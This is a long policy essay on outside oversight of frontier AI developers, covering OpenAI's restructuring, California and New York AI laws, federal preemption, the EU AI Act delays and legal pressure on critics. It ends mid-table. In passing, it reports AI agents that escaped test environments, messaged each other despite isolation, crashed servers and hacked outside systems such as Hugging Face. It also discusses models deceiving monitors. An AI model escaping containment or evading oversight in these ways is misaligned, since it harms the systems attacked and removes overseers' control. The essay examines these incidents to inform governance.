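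Besides having a veto over launches, the committee oversees the company's safety practices in both developing and releasing models. A contract between the foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also reports a duty to warn Delaware of significant changes in corporate governance.

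### Enforcing the conditions, and losing them

Suppose the foundation's board wanted to let ordinary shareholders elect some of the company's directors. The company would need the foundation's written approval, and before giving it the foundation would have to send California a notice containing all the material facts. The 21-day period would not start until the notice was complete. The attorney general could hire experts to study the proposal and charge the foundation for them. But the attorney general has no right under the agreement to simply refuse the change. To stop it, the office would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had broken the agreement or that the foundation's directors had failed in their duties to the charity.

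Attorney General Bonta's office would have a reasonable position in court. OpenAI has accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court over disputes and can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Bonta's promise not to object to the conversion also depends on OpenAI having supplied complete and accurate information. These terms make the agreement much harder for OpenAI to get out of than a safety framework, which it can rewrite alone.

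The agreement's protections for the foundation's control could still end lawfully. They last only while the foundation holds its Class N shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to keep those shares. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control and so require notice. OpenAI and a future attorney general could also agree in writing to end the whole agreement. California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, and the California agreement does not require a hearing or any announcement before it ends.

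Hardly anyone besides the states could intervene. Delaware law does not let the public enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, although the public is the intended beneficiary. Shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, but only if they hold enough shares. Outsiders also cannot easily find out how well the states supervise OpenAI. WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta refused to release its recent communications with OpenAI, citing laws that protect investigative files.

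In mid-November 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the claims about deceptive safety statements. Because the office has already gone to court over safety, any threat it makes to enforce the 2025 agreement is more credible.

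### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, brought a private lawsuit to undo the change of form. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026).

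The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The verdict in OpenAI's favour does not establish whether the conversion was proper. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) adds that the jurors never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped with a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk's own attempts to hire away its staff should count against him. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

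Deadlines for lawsuits cause problems when a change happens in stages. In 2019 a donor could see that OpenAI had a profit-making arm, but also that the nonprofit controlled it and capped its investors' returns. A donor who sued immediately would have had little harm to point to, while one who waited to see whether those limits would hold risked losing the right to sue over the earlier step. The deadlines are there for a fair reason, since investors and employees need to know that old decisions will stand. California law gives the state's attorney general longer, ten years, to bring this kind of action against a charity, which is one reason the agreement with Bonta matters more than Musk's case.

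### How the foundation has used its powers

The trial produced the best public evidence about the Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) included this testimony in a point-by-point review of OpenAI's compliance and found that the company had complied on the committee's power to halt releases. The coalition opposed the conversion, so its finding carries some weight.

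The coalition was less satisfied with the committee's capacity. The members are part-time directors, and it found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". That description is hard to reconcile with the commitments in the California agreement.

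The Hugging Face incident should have tested the arrangement. By the coalition's account, OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, its power to intervene would have been of little use.

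In September, OpenAI met one of the outstanding commitments, the requirement for a second separate director, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once led alignment work at OpenAI, would join the foundation's board and the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment added expertise and independence to the foundation's board, though *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, notes that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

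The foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors if they neglect the mission, but this overlap weakens it because nine of the eleven people voting would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of companies that buy its products. Such ties are common among experienced business leaders and don't prove that anyone has acted badly, but they make it more important for someone else to judge the directors' independence.

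*OpenAI Report Card* also objects that OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The word "safely" did disappear from the mission in OpenAI's tax filings. However, the California agreement protects the mission in the foundation's certificate of incorporation, and a separate clause in the company's charter requires directors to put the mission first on safety. The new wording in the tax filings does not remove that duty.

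### The case for the conversion

OpenAI gave two main reasons for changing its structure. The first was that developing advanced AI takes enormous amounts of capital. In December 2024, the company argued that investors providing this much money wanted ordinary shares and a more conventional structure. Investors in a $6.6 billion funding round two months earlier could reportedly demand their money back if OpenAI failed to convert within two years. The second reason was that a successful company would make the nonprofit rich. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, credits the conversion with giving the foundation access to significant resources.

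The capital argument has held up only in part. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so investors were willing to buy ordinary shares while the nonprofit kept control. This suggests that the company needed to remove the caps on returns more than it needed to end the nonprofit's control. Critics have another explanation for the investors' confidence. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is some evidence that it has, although delaying a release is a much smaller step than giving up a profitable line of business.

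The foundation is richer. Not For Private Gain estimates that new shares issued in the March round diluted its stake to about 22.3 per cent, worth roughly $190 billion. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5 per cent of that. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent a year, which would be $9.5 billion, though OpenAI's foundation is exempt from that rule. The foundation had to build a staff almost from nothing, so its spending may rise. But a larger grants budget would not replace control over the company, because grants cannot stop a dangerous release.

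A stock market listing will put the arrangement under more pressure. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 without committing to a date, according to Fortune (2026). Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told WIRED that it would keep its structure after listing. Not For Private Gain wants written confirmation that the foundation's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights will survive. OpenAI could list without changing either. If it wanted to change the foundation's share rights, the 21-day notice would be the state's best chance to object before new investors bought shares on the new terms.

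### xAI and Anthropic

xAI, Musk's own AI company, dropped its public benefit status with no outside consent at all. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that the company had given up the status by 9 May 2024, while Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its mission was still pending. xAI made no announcement. Its board and shareholders could make the change themselves, and no charity stood above them for an attorney general to protect. The practical loss to outsiders was probably modest, because benefit status places only light duties on directors. But it had cost the company almost nothing to discard, so it could not have offered much protection in a serious dispute.

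Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a charity. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The people who appoint directors are therefore more separate from the directors than at OpenAI, where the boards overlap.

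Anthropic's investors, however, have more power to change the arrangement. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it said a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages. It presented the override as a safeguard in case an untested design went wrong. That is sensible for an experiment, but it makes the trust's independence depend partly on the people whose financial interests it is supposed to balance. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, can lose its special shares only if its own board agrees, and it would normally have to warn the state first. No attorney general has signed an agreement that would give the public 21 days' notice of a similar change at Anthropic.

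## Lawmakers who loosen or delay AI rules

California's attorney general could bargain with OpenAI because state law already gave the office power over charities. No official has comparable power over a purely commercial AI developer unless legislators create it. Legislators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have all tried, but the resulting rules have often been weaker or later than earlier versions.

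### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill had passed the Senate by that margin but fallen six votes short of it in the Assembly. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53.

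The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces both texts as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* and *California SB 53 September 2025*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release, and no internal use beyond training and evaluation, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
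| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down fully before training starts | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026, with a redacted report made public | None; developer describes how it uses third parties |
| Safety plan | Specific enough for a third party to check compliance | Developer describes its approach to ten subjects |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
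| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the computing cost of training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, according to the law firm Pillsbury. These penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

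The two texts also define an incident differently. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception also counts if a model uses it to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore fall outside SB 53's reporting duty.

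Before 2026, California had no law that made developers publish a safety framework or follow it, so SB 53 strengthened outsiders' oversight compared with 2025. Unlike SB 1047, it also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The veto of SB 1047 kept a stronger law than SB 53 from taking effect, but it did not repeal a law Californians already had.

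New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. It drops the ban on release and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is stricter than the California law in requiring incident reports within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise developers.

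Governors of New York often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it. The governor and legislators negotiate these amendments privately. In this case, the public saw legislators vote for a ban on dangerous AI releases and later saw a finished agreement that left out the ban.

### Preemption

These state laws matter more because Congress has passed nothing comparable. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Supporters of preemption have tried to override such laws through a budget bill, an executive order and several proposals for a federal AI statute.

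The House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill in May 2025. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December President Donald Trump signed an executive order with much the same aim. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes an order "banning state-level AI regulations", but a president cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress displaces it.

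In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a statute overriding state laws that burden AI development. The statute would leave states their general powers over matters such as fraud and child protection. The White House also recommended against creating a new federal AI regulator.

Members of Congress have since drafted bills that offer some federal oversight in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the freeze would apply to state laws on AI development, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House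 Democrats rejected the draft within hours. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it too would override state AI laws.

Preemption on these terms could strengthen oversight, since SB 53 requires no audits and gives nobody the power to block a model. But if a three-year freeze on state laws began immediately and regulators took two years to set up the audits, outsiders would have less protection for most of the freeze.

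Neither draft has become law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse at the end of September and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that advances in the technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to continue to differ but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

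### The White House accord

In the absence of a statute, the White House obtained promises. After a meeting with Trump in late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". By Duball's account it asks each company for:

- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment
- enough authority for its oversight staff to stop models from hacking into other systems
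- independent assessments by third parties, which the accord describes only broadly
- an independent committee of the board that reviews internal reports on the controls.

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal agency that acts against companies for deceiving consumers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

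The accord carries no penalties, but state law may provide a little enforcement. California's SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so the state could penalize a signatory that knowingly misreported its controls. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, that penalty would no longer be available.

The federal government has not relied entirely on promises. In June 2026 it issued an order suspending a model that its developer had already released, a stronger intervention than anything in SB 53. This is evidence against the claim that Washington has given up control of AI. But officials have to decide to issue such an order, and a later administration may decide differently. A standing legal duty would apply whatever officials decided, and it would give outsiders a published rule to cite.

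### The European Union's digital omnibus

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and phased it in. Some of its most detailed duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These providers must manage risks, keep records and design their systems so that people can supervise them. In July 2026, days before most of these duties were due to begin, the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the digital omnibus.

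| High-risk systems | Date in the 2024 Act | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The trade association Leaseurope reports the new dates. The omnibus also loosened some other rules and tightened others. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which relaxes a privacy rule. It also lists new prohibited uses of AI and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act keeps its basic approach of matching rules to risks.

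The EU used its normal legislative procedure. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and the European Parliament and national ministers approved it in June. The law firm Garrigues calls its publication on 24 July "very last minute". Companies that had prepared for August had spent money to meet a deadline that was dropped nine days before it arrived, while those that had waited lost nothing. That may encourage companies to wait again in 2027.

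The official reason for the delay was that the EU wanted technical standards to be ready before the Act's duties applied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Companies need these standards to turn the Act's general duties into concrete steps. Governments were late as well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that by early 2025 only 3 of the 27 member states had designated both national authorities that the Act requires. Some delay was defensible, because a law protects few people until companies can comply with it and governments can enforce it.

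This reason is weaker because companies help write the standards. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found industry had outsized influence on the standards, and an industry that benefits from delay has little incentive to finish them quickly. That doesn't show that any company deliberately delayed them. Meta made a similar objection to SB 1047 in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, telling California lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist".

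### Enforcement in Europe and the research exemption

The omnibus delayed one part of the EU's AI law, but not the duties of companies that make general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives outsiders more power over the leading developers than they have had anywhere else.

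The Commission seems ready to use this power. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such incidents, The Next Web reported in October. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The lawyers argue that if the agents were running in tests of unreleased models, this exclusion covers whatever they did.

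The same clause may offer an answer, because its exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent inside another company's servers has left the laboratory. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission could also look at how the companies used the models internally, since supplying a system for one's own use can count as putting it into service.

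If the lawyers are right, the gap dates from 2024, when EU legislators wrote the exclusion, and not from the omnibus. At that time, a model under test could do little damage outside the lab. Models can now attack outside systems during a test, so the same exclusion leaves a more dangerous activity unsupervised. SB 53 is clearer because it requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it.

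### Evidence of industry influence

Industry pressure might explain why so many of these rules came out weaker or later. Researchers call the extreme case regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest because industry used some identifiable means of influencing policymakers. This excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that companies had nothing to do with.

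Researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities and civil society, and the researchers did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. When the experts were shown a table of possible channels of influence, they most often identified agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). Most worried more that companies would obtain weak rules, or none, than that leading companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors.

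Yet most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at the time. They also proposed 14 different goals for regulation, so they might disagree about which outcomes go against the public interest. The interviews took place before the legislature voted on SB 1047. They record informed impressions of influence but do not measure its effects.

Birhane and colleagues tried to count the methods that companies use. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and making exaggerated claims about technology. The researchers then found 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles. The most common specific methods included disregarding existing laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

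The figure of 249 depends on how the articles were coded and which ones were chosen. Two people coded each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on none for 35 articles, and settled their differences by discussion. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum because they seemed relevant, and 40 per cent of those mentioned lobbying, compared with 3 per cent of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The study states that it does not measure the extent of capture, and a count of reported tactics can't show whether any of them changed a law.

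Companies can also influence the law through their safety work. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that practices such as testing models for dangerous abilities can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. One of their examples is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, which cited the "nascency" of the science of evaluation as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Their argument concerns how safety techniques affect a company's legal position, whatever its motives, and they do not claim that the techniques are ineffective.

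SB 53 is a good test of that argument. Its text cites developers' existing frameworks as an industry best practice and requires each company to write its own. Voluntary work therefore did shape the law, in a form that suited the companies. But the law also turned a voluntary practice into a duty with penalties, which is the opposite of what Yew and Judge fear. Anthropic's part in SB 1047 was also mixed, since it told Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

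### Money in the 2026 elections

The clearest figures on influence come from campaign spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The center is an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on such money. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, did most of the campaigning. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic.

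The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records and found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher total, with about $15 million spent for Bores and $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

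AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats over the whole campaign, Stan reports, but most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost in the general election. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, which suggests they knew their support could hurt a candidate.

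Campaign spending can influence policy even when it fails to win a seat. A legislator in another state who saw millions spent against the co-author of an AI law might decide not to propose one. These figures can't measure that effect, but they do show that the companies' spending could not reliably produce a Congress that would vote for preemption.

### When a legislature loosens a rule

Legislators who relax a rule in public, after a debate, are doing the job voters elected them to do. This is a serious objection to describing the omnibus or the veto of SB 1047 as erosion. If every retreat from a strict rule counted as erosion, more regulation would be the only choice voters could legitimately make.

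Stricter rules can also serve private interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws passed in haste tend over time to reflect the preferences of concentrated industries, which have more resources and a greater stake than the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose work AI threatens. These are reasons to design a regulator carefully, and in some cases to prefer a narrower law. They also mean that nobody can tell whether a change erodes oversight just by asking whether it pleased the industry.

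A more useful test is whether people can still notice and correct a mistake after the change. California passes this test. Its legislature can vote for a release ban again next year, and SB 53 requires incident reports and published frameworks that legislators can use to judge whether one is needed. Repealing those reporting duties would be more worrying than losing the ban, even if the same legislators voted for it just as openly, because voters would then know less about whether the repeal was a mistake.

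The omnibus is acceptable for now because two elected bodies approved it, it sets fixed dates, and another postponement would need another vote. Still, an applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects in early 2027 will lack protections that the 2024 Act had promised. A second delay shortly before December 2027, again because the standards were not ready, would be much stronger evidence of erosion, just as renewing a state of emergency is stronger evidence of it than declaring one.

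Preemption is more troubling because it takes the power to correct a mistake away from other elected bodies. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, even if their residents wanted them and however the technology changed, without requiring Congress to replace them. Its supporters also put it in a budget bill that many members had other reasons to support. An ordinary legislative check worked when the Senate voted to remove the moratorium.

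Five months after that vote, the executive order of December 2025 used lawsuits and funding threats to pursue what the Senate had refused to enact. Presidents may lawfully direct the Justice Department to sue, and judges will decide whether the states' laws conflict with the Constitution or federal law. But a state can drop a law to avoid an expensive case or the loss of broadband money, even if no court has ruled against the law and no legislature has voted for preemption.

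## Legal pressure on critics, evaluators and dissenting companies

Governments were using lawsuits and funding threats against newspapers and civic groups long before anyone aimed them at state AI laws. Rogers, whose report for International IDEA covers attacks on the media and civil society, describes seven tactics:

1. Capturing oversight bodies. Ecuador's governing majority appointed the members of two new media regulators, which then fined outlets for offences such as failing to report an event.
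2. Co-opting outlets and organisations, for example by buying a newspaper through a friendly owner.
3. Obstructive regulations, such as registration rules so complicated that groups use up their money complying with them.
4. Restrictions on activities, such as El Salvador's limits on reporting about gangs.
5. Abuse of emergency and anti-terrorism laws.
6. Lawfare, meaning legal harassment through defamation suits, selective audits or trivial prosecutions.
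7. Withholding or redirecting funds, such as state advertising.

These tactics can work even if the government never wins a case. Rogers cites a survey of televised debates in India that found no criticism of Narendra Modi's government in a three-month period. Rogers also quotes a Turkish professor who called the pressure in Turkey ridiculous, "but it sows fear". The tactics can also backfire by mobilising people against the government.

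AI companies can write contracts, demand documents in court and decide who can access their models. Most uses of these powers are ordinary. A use is more worrying if it goes further than its stated purpose requires, and even more worrying if people then stop speaking or investigating.

### Agreements that silence former staff

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused, expecting to lose about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

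Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such a clause and bore his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made a matching promise to them.

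Many employers offer departing staff extra money for a promise not to disparage them. OpenAI instead put at risk pay that people had already earned, and the secrecy meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether a safety researcher who said nothing had no concerns or had signed an agreement. There is some evidence that confidentiality terms deterred people from speaking. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and several of them signed it anonymously. The next month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

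In March 2025, Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. She had signed it when she left in 2017, and had just published *Careless People*, a critical memoir about the company's leaders. Meta took the dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and the day after publication an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The order didn't bind the publisher, and the book became a bestseller.

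Wynn-Williams still testified to a Senate subcommittee that April, partly about Meta's AI work and China. Meta rejected the testimony as false. In September a British MP, Louise Haigh, told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta answered that the figure came from an agreement she had signed voluntarily.

Enforcing a signed contract is an ordinary legal right, and in this case doing so probably increased sales of the memoir. But most former employees have no publisher or Senate invitation, and they would pay more attention to the $50,000. The memoir is mainly about social media, so the case matters to AI oversight mostly as a warning to people who now build Meta's AI models.

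### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In an American civil case, a party's lawyers can issue one to an outsider without asking a judge, and the outsider must comply, object or ask the court to cancel it.

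The recipients included the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project and Encode, which had three full-time staff. A sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for private messages about SB 53, a California AI bill that Encode supported and the legislature was still considering. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

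OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Such questions are normal for a defendant. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, though Encode and the Midas Project both denied that he funded them.

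The requests went well beyond that purpose. A question about Musk's money doesn't require a small group's messages about a state bill, or the names of the journalists it talks to. Of the seven tactics, this is the closest to lawfare, because a large company can send such a demand cheaply, while a group with three employees has to hire a lawyer to answer it. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI executive, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". But the breadth of the requests alone doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, because litigators often ask for too much and expect to negotiate. By Calvin's account, OpenAI also didn't pursue the matter after Encode refused to hand over documents.

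The clearest sign of harm was that the Midas Project had trouble getting insurance after the subpoena, according to Johnston. That could restrict a watchdog's publishing more than any court order would. The Midas Project still accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, and Calvin's colleagues at Encode kept lobbying for AI laws. Any groups that decided not to criticise OpenAI because of the subpoenas would be much harder to find, since they would have had no reason to announce it.

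### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 has covered part of this problem since January 2026. It bars developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. It also bars developers from punishing those employees for such reports. They can report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

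The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers. It also doesn't cover statements to journalists or the public. A safety researcher can therefore report a serious danger to the Attorney General whatever a contract says, but could still break a non-disparagement promise by describing the same danger to a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

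Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former workers. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Former employees already know things about a developer's models, but outside evaluators have to get access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that researchers who test public models without an invitation can lose their accounts or face legal action under the terms of service. To examine unreleased models and internal records, evaluators usually need an invitation. The developer then decides what they see, how much of it they may publish, and whether to invite them back.

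METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated how large that speed-up already was.

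| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the August Risk Report, and nothing else | Could redact any part or veto publication | Nothing |
| Automated research, 5 November | A private version of the same report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | METR describes every redaction important to its conclusions |
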